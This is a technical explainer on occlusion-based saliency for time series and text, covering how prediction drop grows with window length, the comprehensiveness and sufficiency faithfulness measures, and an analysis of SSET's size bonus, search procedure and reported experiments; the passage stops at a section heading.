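# Comparing salient subsequences of different lengths: prediction drop, size penalties and faithfulness

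## What is a salient subsequence, and how is it scored?

A salient subsequence is a stretch of a sequence on which a model's prediction strongly depends, such as a few seconds of a heart trace, a clause in a film review or two sentences in a long document. Finding these stretches is one way to explain a single decision by a machine-learning model that is too complicated to interpret directly. The usual method is to replace a stretch of the input with something uninformative, run the model again and record how far its score falls. A large fall counts as evidence that the stretch mattered.

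Candidate subsequences are hard to compare when they differ in length. For example, a classifier might receive sixty seconds of skin-conductance readings from a wrist sensor and give a probability of 0.90 that the wearer is under stress. Replacing one five-second stretch lowers the probability to 0.50, and replacing a forty-second stretch lowers it to 0.45. The longer stretch is the better explanation by prediction drop alone, with a drop of 0.45 against 0.40, but it covers two thirds of the recording and gives a reader little idea of where to look.

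Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2024), in *SSET*, encountered this problem while explaining classifiers that detect emotional states from physiological sensors. They argued that when two subsequences of different sizes cause the same loss, the smaller one is more informative because the reader needs less effort to understand it. This rule breaks ties, but it doesn't determine whether the slightly larger loss from the longer subsequence in the case above justifies its thirty-five extra seconds.

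### Occlusion, step by step

The usual name for the replace-and-rerun procedure is occlusion. Let x be a sequence of T elements, which may be time steps, words or sentences, and let f(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts, usually a probability. Choose a window w, meaning a run of consecutive elements. Its size, |w|, is the number of elements in it. Then choose a replacement value to put where those elements stood, and run the model on the altered sequence, keeping track of the same class even if the model now favours another. The prediction drop is the difference between the two scores:

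D(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Here "x without w" has the replacement value inside the window and the original values everywhere else. If the score is a probability, D(w) lies between −1 and 1. A negative drop means that the score rose when the window was replaced. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found many words with negative drops when they tested a sentiment classifier. For example, "Skip work to see it at the first opportunity" is praise, and the model's score for positive sentiment rose when they erased "skip".

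Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) give a full-sized example in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, where a network recognises disturbances in mains electricity from voltage waveforms. Each waveform has 640 samples, or ten cycles at 50 hertz. They move a window of 64 samples, exactly one cycle, along the waveform eight samples at a time and set the samples inside it to zero. The window has (640 − 64)/8 + 1 = 73 positions, so mapping one waveform takes 74 runs of the model, including one on the original. Each sample's score is the average drop across all the windows that covered it, which is eight windows except near the ends.

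*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) also applied occlusion, among other methods, to a network that detects depression from two-second recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, each 400 time steps long. Chen and colleagues fixed the window length in advance. Any fixed length is a compromise, because too long a window blurs the location of the evidence and too short a window may not change the model's output at all. The problem of ranking short windows against long ones arises only when the length can vary. A sequence of 640 samples contains 640 × 641 / 2 = 205,120 windows, and a search through all of them needs a rule for comparing a window of 30 samples with one of 300.

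Occlusion was first used on images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over photographs to find out whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In one photograph, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Li and colleagues (2016) applied occlusion to words and also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, describe a version for text that sets a word's vector, the list of numbers representing it inside the network, to zero. This version requires one additional run of the network per word.

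Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, later showed that occlusion belongs to a family of at least 26 methods. They differ in how they remove parts of the input, which model output they measure, and how they summarize each part's influence. Much of the literature concentrates on the removal step, but window length matters mostly in the last step, when the drops are used to rank the windows.

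### What to put in the gap

D(w) depends on the replacement value as well as on the window. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) reports that most explanation frameworks use an all-zero series by default, and proposes an average of one prototype per class instead. What zero represents depends on the data. In the artificial series of *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), standardisation has moved the mean to zero, so replacing a value with zero replaces it with the average. In a raw voltage waveform, a whole cycle of zeros resembles a short power cut, which is itself a kind of disturbance.

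Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. On four standard datasets and two kinds of network, they replaced time points with zeros, random noise, local averages, sign-flipped values and a range of constants from −2 to 2. They replaced the supposedly important points first, then the unimportant ones first, and compared how much the predictions suffered. The result depended on both the replacement value and the class. On FordB, a two-class dataset, one of their networks hardly reacted to any of the replacements when the recording belonged to one class, but reacted strongly for many recordings of the other. They suggest that a network can come to associate a particular value with a particular class, so writing that value over an important window may strengthen the prediction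 it ought to weaken. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the measured differences are reason enough to compare two drops only when they come from the same replacement value or procedure.

Fouladgar and colleagues take their replacement values from training recordings of other classes, arguing that real data keep the altered series realistic. This is reasonable for a whole signal but less certain for a window in the middle of one, because the joins may be unrealistic even if both pieces are realistic.

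### Removing the evidence and keeping only the evidence

The prediction drop measures the loss when a window disappears. One can also run the opposite test and keep the window while removing everything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both tests for text models. Their benchmark deals in rationales, a rationale being a part of a text that serves as the explanation of a model's prediction about it. For a rationale r:

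- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r), where higher is better
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone), where lower is better

When the rationale is a single window, its comprehensiveness is D(w). The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the rationale is enough. LIME is a popular explanation method that fits a simple model around one prediction. On the benchmark's film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for words in random order. These figures are averages over several sizes, from the top 1 percent of words to the top half.

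Both tests are attempts to measure faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. They prove that the two tests can put the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An invented example makes it easy to see how. Suppose a sentiment model gives the phrase "not bad, great" a score of 0.90 for positive:

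| Candidate | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "great" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Deleting "not" lowers the prediction score more, because it leaves "bad" in place. But "great" is enough to produce the prediction by itself, and "not" isn't. Which word is the better explanation depends on whether the explanation is meant to show that the prediction depended on the word, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the word was enough, which sufficiency tests. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about rationales in general, that a selection of words alone doesn't show which of the two claims someone is making.

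### Twelve steps and four windows

A small artificial example will make it possible to compare scoring rules on the same numbers. A recording has 12 steps, and the model's original score is 0.90. Replacing steps 1 to 12 one at a time costs, in hundredths, 1, 1, 1, 18, 20, 16, 1, 1, 1, 24, 1 and 1. The costs add up, so the drop for a window is the sum of the costs of its steps. There is a cluster of evidence at steps 4 to 6, a single strong step at 10, and very little anywhere else. Four windows are of interest:

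| Window | Steps | Size | Share of the sequence | Drop D(w) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| B | 4 to 6 | 3 | 25% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| C | 4 to 10 | 7 | 58% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| E | 1 to 12 | 12 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The raw drop ranks E first, then C, B and A, which is the order of their sizes. Sufficiency gives the same ranking because, in this additive example, the drop from removing a window and the drop from removing everything else always sum to 0.86. E's score doesn't depend on where the contributions are located, since D(E) compares the recording with a blank one and would still be 0.86 if they were in a different order.

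Real models rarely behave as simply as this toy example. In one exception, Arras and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, and the occlusion scores at those two positions correlated perfectly with the numbers. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, use the phrase "not interesting" to show why language is different. Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion gives that word a negative score even though it looks like praise by itself. The negative force comes from the combination, and adding separate scores for "not" and "interesting" doesn't capture it. In a real model, D(w) must therefore be measured by replacing the whole window at once. The toy example shows how a scoring rule treats a given set of drops, but it doesn't predict the drops a network will produce.

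A ranking of windows should be faithful to the model, with high ranks going to evidence the prediction depended on. It should also be useful to a reader who has limited attention and wants to know where to look. Both aims differ from plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale plausible when people find it agreeable, whether or not the model relied on it. In their film reviews, word rankings taken from the network's attention weights agreed better than LIME's rankings with the passages people had marked, but had lower comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187).

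Window E does well on the first aim, since the prediction certainly depended on the recording, but fails on the second, because the reader already knew that. Window A is the easiest to understand, but removing it leaves the score at 0.66, and it includes none of the cluster at steps 4 to 6. The harder choice is between B and C. Going from B to C adds 0.27 to the drop, 0.24 of it from step 10. The other three added steps are included only because a window has to be unbroken.

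## Why does a longer window usually cause a larger drop?

In the twelve-step recording, longer windows caused larger drops because every step contributed a positive amount to the drop and the contributions added up. Neither condition is guaranteed in real models, but longer windows still tend to cause larger drops. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) start from this tendency in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Since larger changes to an input have a larger effect on average, they look for small changes that have a large effect. Four separate mechanisms produce the tendency, and they don't all matter equally when someone searches for the best window of each size instead of choosing windows at random.

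### Nesting

Suppose that replacing more of a sequence never raises the model's score. If a window w lies inside a longer window v, then

f(x without v) ≤ f(x without w)

and subtracting both sides from f(x) gives D(v) ≥ D(w). In the example, C contains both A and B, so under this assumption it has to cause at least as large a drop as either of them. The whole sequence contains every window, so no window can beat it. At worst it ties for first place.

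The argument also applies to the best window of each size. Any window shorter than the sequence fits inside another that is one step longer, so the largest drop at size k + 1 is at least the largest drop at size k. A plot of the largest drop against size, called the size-effect curve, therefore rises or stays level, and a more careful search won't change that. Nesting doesn't determine which of two separate windows, such as A and B, has the larger drop.

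Fong and colleagues tested a similar assumption on photographs. For each of several areas, they searched for the region that kept the class score highest when they blurred everything outside it. Then they checked whether a larger area always gave a score at least as high. It did for 98.45 percent of the images in ImageNet's validation set, a standard collection of photographs. That figure is somewhat inflated because they compared only areas smaller than the one at which the region alone matched the full photograph's score. This excludes the range where adding more of the image is most likely to lower the score. They normally used six areas, from 5 to 80 percent, so a photograph whose best 5 or 10 percent already matched the full score left no two areas to compare and passed automatically.

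### Accumulation

Nesting implies that a longer window causes at least as large a drop as any window inside it, but not how much larger the drop is. If the effects of single steps add up and average m per step, the expected drop for a window of size |w| is m × |w|. In the twelve-step recording, the average drop per step is 0.86/12, or about 0.07, so seven average steps lower the prediction by about 0.50 even if none of them stands out.

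Window length affects the size of the drop even when the average effect of a step is zero. If each step raises or lowers the score at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of σ, the variances add. The total change for a window then has a variance of |w|σ² and a typical size of σ√|w|. With σ = 0.01, a window of 25 steps typically changes the score by 0.05 and a window of 400 steps by 0.20. Half of these changes are rises, but ranking windows by drop puts the falls first, and the largest falls come mostly from long windows. If neighbouring steps tend to move the score in the same direction, as they may in smooth sensor data, the typical change grows faster than √|w|.

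Some procedures ignore the sign of the change in the score. Šarčević and Frid averaged the absolute change over windows of 50 time steps to find out which electrodes mattered. This doesn't distort a comparison between electrodes when all the windows are the same length. If the lengths differed, using absolute values would rate longer windows higher even where the recording contained only noise.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, measured the effect of length on product titles, which naturally vary in length. They studied recommender systems that give a language model the titles of products a customer has bought and ask it to generate the title of the next one. Some titles take up more tokens (words or fragments of words) than others. The researchers removed the titles from the prompt one at a time and recorded how strongly each removal affected the generated recommendation. The average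 effect rose steadily with the length of the title. The model's total attention to the title's tokens also rose with length, roughly in a straight line.

They treat this as a bias, since an item can gain influence just by having more tokens. The removal experiment alone can't establish that, because a long title may also give the model more information about the customer. When they forced every title to four tokens, results didn't consistently improve, and for office products a measure of how highly the right product ranked among the top five suggestions fell from 0.0105 to 0.0060. The extra tokens apparently carried some useful information. But their full system, which reduces the attention given to long items, scored 0.0224 on the same measure, against 0.0218 without that adjustment, so at least part of the extra influence wasn't needed, although the gain is small. The same ambiguity arises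 when training rewards a language model for the drops its citations cause, since longer citations can earn more reward whether or not they contain better evidence.

### Coverage

Unlike accumulation, which needs many small effects, coverage can make a longer window cause a larger drop even when only one step has a large effect. If a single step decides the prediction and is equally likely to be any of T steps, a window of size k chosen without knowing where that step is contains it with probability k/T. In a recording of 640 samples, a window of 64 has a 10 percent chance of causing the full drop, and a window of 320 has a 50 percent chance.

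Longer windows have an even greater advantage when the evidence is a cluster of steps and the prediction drops only if the whole cluster is removed. In a twelve-step recording, a cluster of three steps can start in ten places. A three-step window contains the whole cluster in one of those ten cases, and a seven-step window contains it in five, so a window a little over twice as long is five times as likely to contain the cluster.

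Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, worked out a related quantity for DNA. A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA, usually at a short characteristic pattern called a motif. One common way to test an explanation method is to take the stretch it ranks highest, with the same length as the motif, and measure how much of the motif it covers. For a motif of length L placed at random in a sequence of length T, the expected share covered by a fixed stretch is

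L / (T − L + 1)

With T = 512, the chance level is 0.020 for the protein MAX, whose motif has 10 letters, and 0.038 for CTCF, whose motif has 19. Across 268 proteins, it varied 3.6-fold, from 0.0118 to 0.0427, because of motif length alone. Real motifs also cluster near the middle of the sequences, since researchers cut the sequences around known binding sites. Accounting for this raised the chance level for CTCF to 0.0697. These figures measure overlap with a known motif, not prediction drops, but the drop depends on the same overlap wherever the model relies on the motif.

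Coverage inflates the average drop of long windows more than their best drop. If a single step determines the prediction, a search will find the window that contains only that step. Many longer windows will match its drop, but none will exceed it. If the decisive step is number 320 of 640, then 320 × 321 = 102,720 of the 205,120 possible windows contain it. About half of all windows therefore tie for the largest drop, and the raw drop gives no reason to prefer the one that contains only that step.

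### Distortion

Replacing a window with filler also makes the input unusual, and more so as the window grows. A model trained on ordinary film reviews has had no training examples in which filler replaces two thirds of the words. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they don't resemble the training data. The model's score may fall because the evidence is gone, because the text is strange, or for both reasons.

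Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and its judgments are then explained by replacing each word with a special mask token. That token never appears in the sentiment training, so the model's score for it can't come from anything it learned there. The score depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on other design choices. Every drop is therefore a real score minus an arbitrary one.

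Whether this makes the drop wrong is debatable. An earlier objection was that we can't tell whether missing information or strange input caused the fall. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the score. Their own objection is that readers misunderstand the result. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, but it partly reflects accidents of training instead. On this view, a large drop from a long window is accurate, but it doesn't measure what the reader wanted to know.

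Han and Kim's DNA models show how the distortion can grow with the amount replaced. DNABERT-2 groups letters into tokens before processing them, and masked letters break up the groups. A 512-letter sequence averaged 111.5 tokens when intact, 186.2 with 50 letters masked, 253.1 with 100 masked and 445.9 with 300 masked. With 300 masked, the model was missing those letters and also processing four times as many tokens as before. HyenaDNA treats each letter as its own token, so masking did not increase its token count.

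Replacing the entire sequence removes all the evidence, so it ought to produce the largest drop available. Han and Kim ran this check for five proteins with two replacements, a neutral letter that stands for "unknown" and a string of random DNA letters. The drops below follow from their average scores:

| Protein | Original score | Drop with every letter unknown | Drop with random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
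| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.232 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.841 | 0.012 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.717 | −0.029 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.558 | −0.238 |
| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

For TBP, random letters scored higher than real binding sites, so removing everything produced a negative drop. For CTCF, a sequence made up entirely of unknown letters still scored 0.596, a positive prediction. The error that distortion adds can therefore raise or lower the drop, depending on the model and the replacement value, and it can be larger for longer windows.

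Hase and colleagues propose training the model on such inputs. They add a second copy of each training example in which only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words remain, chosen at random, with the label unchanged. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much more robust to replaced words. It requires retraining, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. A simpler precaution is to keep the sequence at its original length. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), a study of language models' written reasoning, does this by replacing each stretch with a filler token repeated as many times as the stretch had tokens. The remaining text keeps its position, but a longer stretch still adds more filler.

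### Length curves on four text datasets

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, plotted comprehensiveness and sufficiency against the length of the rationale. They used film-review sentences (18 words on average), news items (36), reading-comprehension passages (305) and abstracts of medical trials (363). They ranked the words of each text with five explanation methods and once at random. They rescaled both measures so that higher is better. Rescaled comprehensiveness is the drop as a share of the drop from blanking the whole text.

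Both measures generally rose with length, for the random ranking as well as for the real methods. The words in these rationales needn't be next to each other, but the top 20 percent always includes the top 10 percent, so both measures should rise with length, at least on average. Because the random ranking shows the same pattern, the methods' skill at finding evidence can't be the only reason longer rationales score better. In one medical abstract, removing a random fifth of the words caused 85 percent of the drop from blanking everything, while removing the fifth ranked highest by DeepLift, an established method, caused 81 percent.

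Zhao and Aletras also calculated each measure's diagnosticity, which is how often it scored a real method's rationale above a random one. Diagnosticity generally fell as rationales grew longer, because a large random selection contains enough of the evidence to score comparably. On the reading-comprehension passages, rationales covering 30 percent of the text scored better than those covering 20 percent, but their scores were a less reliable sign of a good explanation. Even when results from several lengths were combined, comprehensiveness scored the real method higher in only 39 percent of comparisons.

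They avoid choosing a length by altering every word a little. Their version of comprehensiveness randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero, and more of them for words that the explanation method scores as important. This raised diagnosticity to 53 percent on average. The measure works for comparing explanation methods, but a reader who wants to know which passage to look at still needs one of a definite length.

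The exception was the comprehensiveness curve for the medical abstracts, which changed less with length than the others. Zhao and Aletras suggest that removing 2 percent of a text, about six words out of 300, may already take out every word that matters for the task. Removing more words would then have little further effect.

### When longer windows don't win

In the medical abstracts, the score has probably fallen close to its floor. A probability can't go below zero, so the drop can't exceed the original score, and many models still give a score above zero when the evidence is gone. In a porcupine photograph that Fong and colleagues examined, blurring the most important 20 percent of the image lowered the class score about as much as blurring all of it, so a larger region containing that part could lower the score little further. Repeated evidence produces the opposite pattern, in which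 the score hardly drops until the window is long enough to remove every copy.

A longer window can also cause a smaller drop than a shorter one inside it, if the added part contains evidence against the prediction. In the same photograph, the best 15 percent of the picture scored higher with the rest blurred than the full picture did, so replacing the other 85 percent produced a negative drop. In text, the word "skip" counted against the prediction in the favourable review quoted earlier. *Beyond Uniform Credit* calls a stretch of reasoning a "distractor" if masking it makes the model's answer more probable.

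Maji, Bali and colleagues (2020), in *Exclusion and Inclusion*, use such reversals to decide where a phrase ends. For long texts, their method removes one word, then that word and the next, and so on as long as each extra word lowers the score further. They report that these runs are generally no longer than about ten words, even in texts of 5,000 words. A run ends when the score rises or stays the same, so run lengths don't show how often nesting fails, but they do suggest that the drop seldom grows for long without interruption.

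The stopping rule can end a window too early and miss strong evidence later in the recording. Suppose that step 8 of the twelve-step recording counted against the prediction, so that replacing it raised the score by 0.08. Extending window B from steps 4–6 to steps 4–8 would then reduce its drop from 0.54 to 0.47. A run starting at step 4 would stop after step 7 and never reach the strong evidence at step 10, although the full window C would still have a drop of 0.72.

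Masking more of a sequence can sometimes raise the score substantially. Han and Kim masked the letters of CTCF sequences in order of importance, starting from an average score of 0.676. The score fell to 0.555 with 32 letters masked, rose to 0.767 with 128 masked, a quarter of the sequence, and ended at 0.596 with everything masked. The 128 letters include the first 32, so masking a set of letters can cause a smaller drop than masking only part of it. For the unresponsive FordB recordings that Baer and colleagues tested, predictions hardly changed even with up to half of the time points replaced, so long and short windows would cause almost the same drop.

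Some evaluations assume the expected shape or impose it. *ShapeX* (2025) tests explanations on 112 time-series datasets by replacing the steps that an explanation ranks lowest and tracking how quickly accuracy declines. A slow decline counts in the explanation's favour. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which evaluates models that reason about images and text, replaces each point on a deletion curve with the lowest value reached so far. Applied to the CTCF scores, this would produce a curve that falls to 0.555 and stays there, without the rise to 0.767. The smoothing makes curves easier to compare but removes the evidence that a longer selection did worse.

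Ties at the floor are harmless if the tie-breaking rule favours the smaller window, as the one from Fouladgar and colleagues does. But measured scores seldom tie exactly. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two explanations of the same synthetic image of a digit, one focused and one that also marks many pixels the classifier clearly didn't use. Removing the marked pixels left a score of 0.118 for both. Adding them back instead gave 0.981 for the focused explanation and 0.986 for the larger one, so that test would rank the larger explanation higher by 0.005.

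## How does adding a bonus for short windows work?

Fouladgar and colleagues turned their tie-breaking preference for smaller windows into a number, which also affects near-ties. Their explainer, SSET (short for Swapping–Sliding Explanation), adds a bonus to each window's drop, and the bonus shrinks as the window grows:

score(w) = min( D(w) + λ × exp(−|w|/T), 1 )

Here λ is the penalty weight, exp is the exponential function and "min" caps the score at 1. The published formula ignores the sign of the drop, which makes no difference for windows that lower the model's score. SSET gives the central step of each window the full score and the other steps 0.9 times that score, on the assumption that the central step causes the drop. If windows overlap, each step keeps the highest score it receives. Steps outside every selected window get zero.

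Each recording combines several sensor signals, such as heart activity, skin conductance and movement. In the published experiments, recordings last three seconds at ten readings per second, so T is 30. Fouladgar and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

### The strength of the bonus

At these settings, a 3-step window gets a bonus of 0.0905, an 11-step window gets 0.0693 and the full 30 steps get 0.0368. A 3-step window therefore ranks below an 11-step window if its drop is more than about 0.021 smaller. The largest difference in bonus, between a single step and the whole recording, is only 0.06, so any larger difference in drop determines the ranking.

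In the 60-second stress recording, adding the bonus with λ at 0.1 doesn't change the ranking. The 5-second window scores 0.40 + 0.092 = 0.492, and the 40-second window still scores slightly higher, at 0.45 + 0.051 = 0.501. λ would have to exceed 0.123 to reverse the order.

Because of the exponential, each additional step also reduces the bonus by less than the one before. With T at 30, widening a window from one step to two reduces the bonus by 0.0032, while widening it from 29 steps to 30 reduces it by 0.0012. The formula therefore penalizes widening least when a window is already long, whereas a linear penalty would subtract the same amount for every added step.

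In the twelve-step recording, an extra step costs at most 0.008 at λ = 0.1, while even the weakest steps add 0.01 to the drop. Every extension pays for itself, and window E, the whole recording, stays on top. The table gives the scores for three values of λ:

| Window | Size | Drop | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.24 | 0.332 | 0.516 | 0.792 |
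| B | 3 | 0.54 | 0.618 | 0.774 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 0.81 | 0.866 | 0.977 | 1 |
| E | 12 | 0.86 | 0.897 | 0.970 | 1 |

C overtakes E once λ passes 0.263, the difference between their drops (0.05) divided by the difference between their exponentials (0.190). Removing a single weak step from E raises its score only if λ is above 0.313, but removing all five that separate it from C raises the score once λ passes 0.263, because later removals need a smaller λ to be worthwhile. When λ is between these two values, a search that trims E one step at a time could stop before it reaches C.

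### What the cap does

Without the cap, B would overtake C at λ = 1.22, but C reaches the maximum of 1 at λ = 0.341 and B reaches it at λ = 0.591, so B can at best tie with C. C is the sole winner only while λ is between 0.263 and 0.381, because E also reaches 1 at λ = 0.381 and ties with C again from then on. Someone who kept raising λ to get shorter explanations would therefore lose the distinction between C and E.

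Fouladgar and colleagues introduced both λ and the cap to keep scores from exceeding 1, which suits an importance map with a fixed colour scale. Dividing every score by 1 + λ would also keep scores below 1, but without changing the ranking. At λ = 0.1, the cap affects only very large drops. For 3-step windows, it takes effect at drops above 0.91, so drops of 0.92 and 0.97 would both score 1.

Another weakness of an added bonus is that a window gets it even without lowering the prediction. In a 30-step recording, a single step with a drop of zero would score 0.097, while the whole recording with a drop of 0.05 would score 0.087. SSET avoids this by scoring only windows that have already passed a separate test.

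### How SSET finds its windows

The search has two stages, swapping and sliding. In the swapping stage, SSET searches for important signals. It samples ten training recordings from other classes that are close to the recording being explained. It then replaces one whole signal at a time, such as skin conductance, with the same signal from each of these recordings. A signal counts as important if any of its swaps brings the score for the original class to 0.5 or below. If no swap does, SSET samples again, up to ten times, and then searches more distant recordings.

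The earlier *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) also replaces whole signals with ones from training recordings, and it adds a penalty for each signal replaced. Unlike that method, SSET then identifies which part of the signal mattered. If no single signal is enough, SSET tries pairs.

In the sliding stage, SSET keeps the borrowed signal that caused the largest drop and copies only a short piece of it into the original. The piece is initially three steps long, with a central step and one neighbour on each side. SSET tries it at every position and accepts each window that brings the score to 0.5 or below. If no window passes, SSET widens the window and slides it along the signal again; otherwise, the search ends.

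The search must end, because replacing the entire signal already passed the test in the swapping stage, but it can take many runs of the model. If each widening adds one neighbour on either side, a search that stops at a window of 11 steps has tried five sizes at 30 positions each, or 150 altered recordings for one signal.

*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) had already used a similar search order in its Native Guide method. The method replaces a short stretch with values from a training recording of another class, then lengthens the stretch until the model's decision changes. This search order favours short stretches without adding a bonus to a score. The stopping condition is also stricter than SSET's when there are more than two classes. With four emotional states, for example, the original state can fall to a score of 0.45 and still be the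 most probable, so Native Guide would keep lengthening the stretch.

Both methods depend on the training recordings they borrow from. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, warns that such methods may do worse if the dataset has few suitable examples of the other class. For SSET, an unsuitable example could mean a wider window, because it might take a longer piece of that example to lower the score. Fouladgar and colleagues checked whether more distant examples led to wider windows and found almost no correlation (0.12 on one dataset and −0.03 on the other). Distance is therefore an unlikely cause of wide windows, but two examples at the same distance could still produce windows of different sizes.

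### Which windows does the bonus compare?

The search stops at the first size that works, so every accepted window in a signal has the same size, except any cut off by the beginning or end of the recording. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to all windows of that size and cannot change which of them ranks first. Combined with the cap, it can only erase score differences between windows with very large drops.

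The bonus can change the order of two signals within a recording if their searches stopped at different window sizes, and it can change the order of windows from different recordings. The first case is uncommon, since Fouladgar and colleagues report that only one signal was important in most test cases. When SSET uses a pair of signals, both get the same window size, so the bonus does not change their order.

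The search is the main reason windows stay short. In the stress example, both windows bring the score to 0.50 or below. SSET would accept the five-second window and stop, so it would never measure the forty-second window, which ranks higher under the formula.

The same happens in the twelve-step recording, where the original score is 0.90 and a window needs a drop of at least 0.40 to pass. The only three-step window that passes is B, which covers steps 4 to 6 and leaves a score of 0.36. The search ends there, although the formula ranks B third. Step 5 gets a score of 0.618, and steps 4 and 6 get 0.556 each.

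Step 10 gets no salience, even though it causes the largest drop of any single step. Replacing steps 9 to 11 leaves a score of 0.64, so that window fails the test, and the search stops before windows are long enough to include both step 10 and the cluster. A reader of the resulting map would conclude that step 10 was irrelevant, when in fact it contributed too little to pass the test on its own.

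The threshold affects the choice between B and C much more than λ does. If a window had to bring the score down to 0.30 instead of 0.50, B would fail, and so would every window of five steps. At seven steps, C would pass, and so would the window from step 5 to step 11. Fouladgar and colleagues call 0.5 an intuitive choice and suggest testing other values in future work.

A fixed threshold also requires different drops for different recordings. To reach a threshold of 0.5, a prediction that starts at 0.55 has to fall by only 0.05, while one that starts at 0.99 has to fall by 0.49. Confident predictions will tend to get longer windows for this reason alone, so a longer window in one recording doesn't show that its evidence was more spread out.

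Overlapping windows add another complication, because each gets its own bonus but the reader sees them merged. One published example uses an accelerometer signal to explain the prediction "neutral". Steps 10 to 27 score above 0.8, and a few steps on either side score about 0.7. Seven-step windows would produce roughly this pattern if they passed at 18 consecutive positions. Each window would get a bonus of 0.079, but the map highlights a block of 23 steps, and a single window of that length would get 0.046.

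### What the experiments measured

Fouladgar and colleagues tested SSET on 200 recordings from each of two datasets, WESAD and MAHNOB-HCI. WESAD has eight signals from chest-worn sensors and four states: neutral, amusement, stress and meditation. The researchers used seven signals and three states from MAHNOB-HCI: amusement, happiness and surprise.

The most common window size was 11 steps on WESAD, a little over a second, and 8 steps on MAHNOB-HCI. The average was 9. About 5 percent of the test cases had windows of five steps or fewer. The size of 8 is surprising, because a window with equal numbers of steps on both sides of a central step should have an odd number of steps. The paper doesn't explain this, but some windows may have been cut short at the edge of a recording.

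In *CN-waterfall*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2021) trained the classifier being explained, their own network, on a random 80 percent of the data. Each three-second recording starts one second after the previous one, so a test recording can share two of its three seconds with a training recording. The same people also appear in both sets. The window sizes therefore come from a classifier tested on data very similar to its training data, and they might be different for new wearers.

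They compared SSET with LIME and two other explainers, integrated gradients and Dynamask. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a neutral input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the score is to each element along the way. Dynamask learns a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each element to keep.

The comparison used three measures. "Precision" is the average drop that the altered recordings caused, "informativeness" is the number of time steps in the explanation, and "similarity" is the distance between the altered recordings and the original, where lower is better.

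| Explainer | Drop, WESAD | Drop, MAHNOB-HCI | Steps | Distance, WESAD | Distance, MAHNOB-HCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSET | 0.10 | 0.07 | 9 | 2.02 | 3.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.03 | 30 | 1.46 | 2.23 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.02 | 30 | 15.49 | 16.51 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

SSET caused the largest drops with the fewest steps, but it was slow. On WESAD it took about three hours, compared with one hour for Dynamask and one minute each for LIME and integrated gradients. On MAHNOB-HCI, SSET and Dynamask each took about an hour, while LIME and integrated gradients again took about a minute each.

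None of these measures tests the bonus. SSET calculates its importance scores only after it has chosen the windows, and the drop, the number of steps and the distance all follow from that choice. As the method is described, setting λ to zero would leave SSET's row in the table unchanged. Fouladgar and colleagues say only that they set λ empirically and report no results for other values.

The drops in the table are also hard to reconcile with the threshold. If every window in the average had brought the score to 0.5 or below, an average drop of 0.10 would mean the original scores averaged at most 0.60. *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2022) reports that the classifier is 99 percent accurate, which makes such low scores implausible. The drop in the accelerometer example was 0.8. The average may include windows that failed the test, but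 the paper gives no breakdown.

### Was the comparison with other explainers fair?
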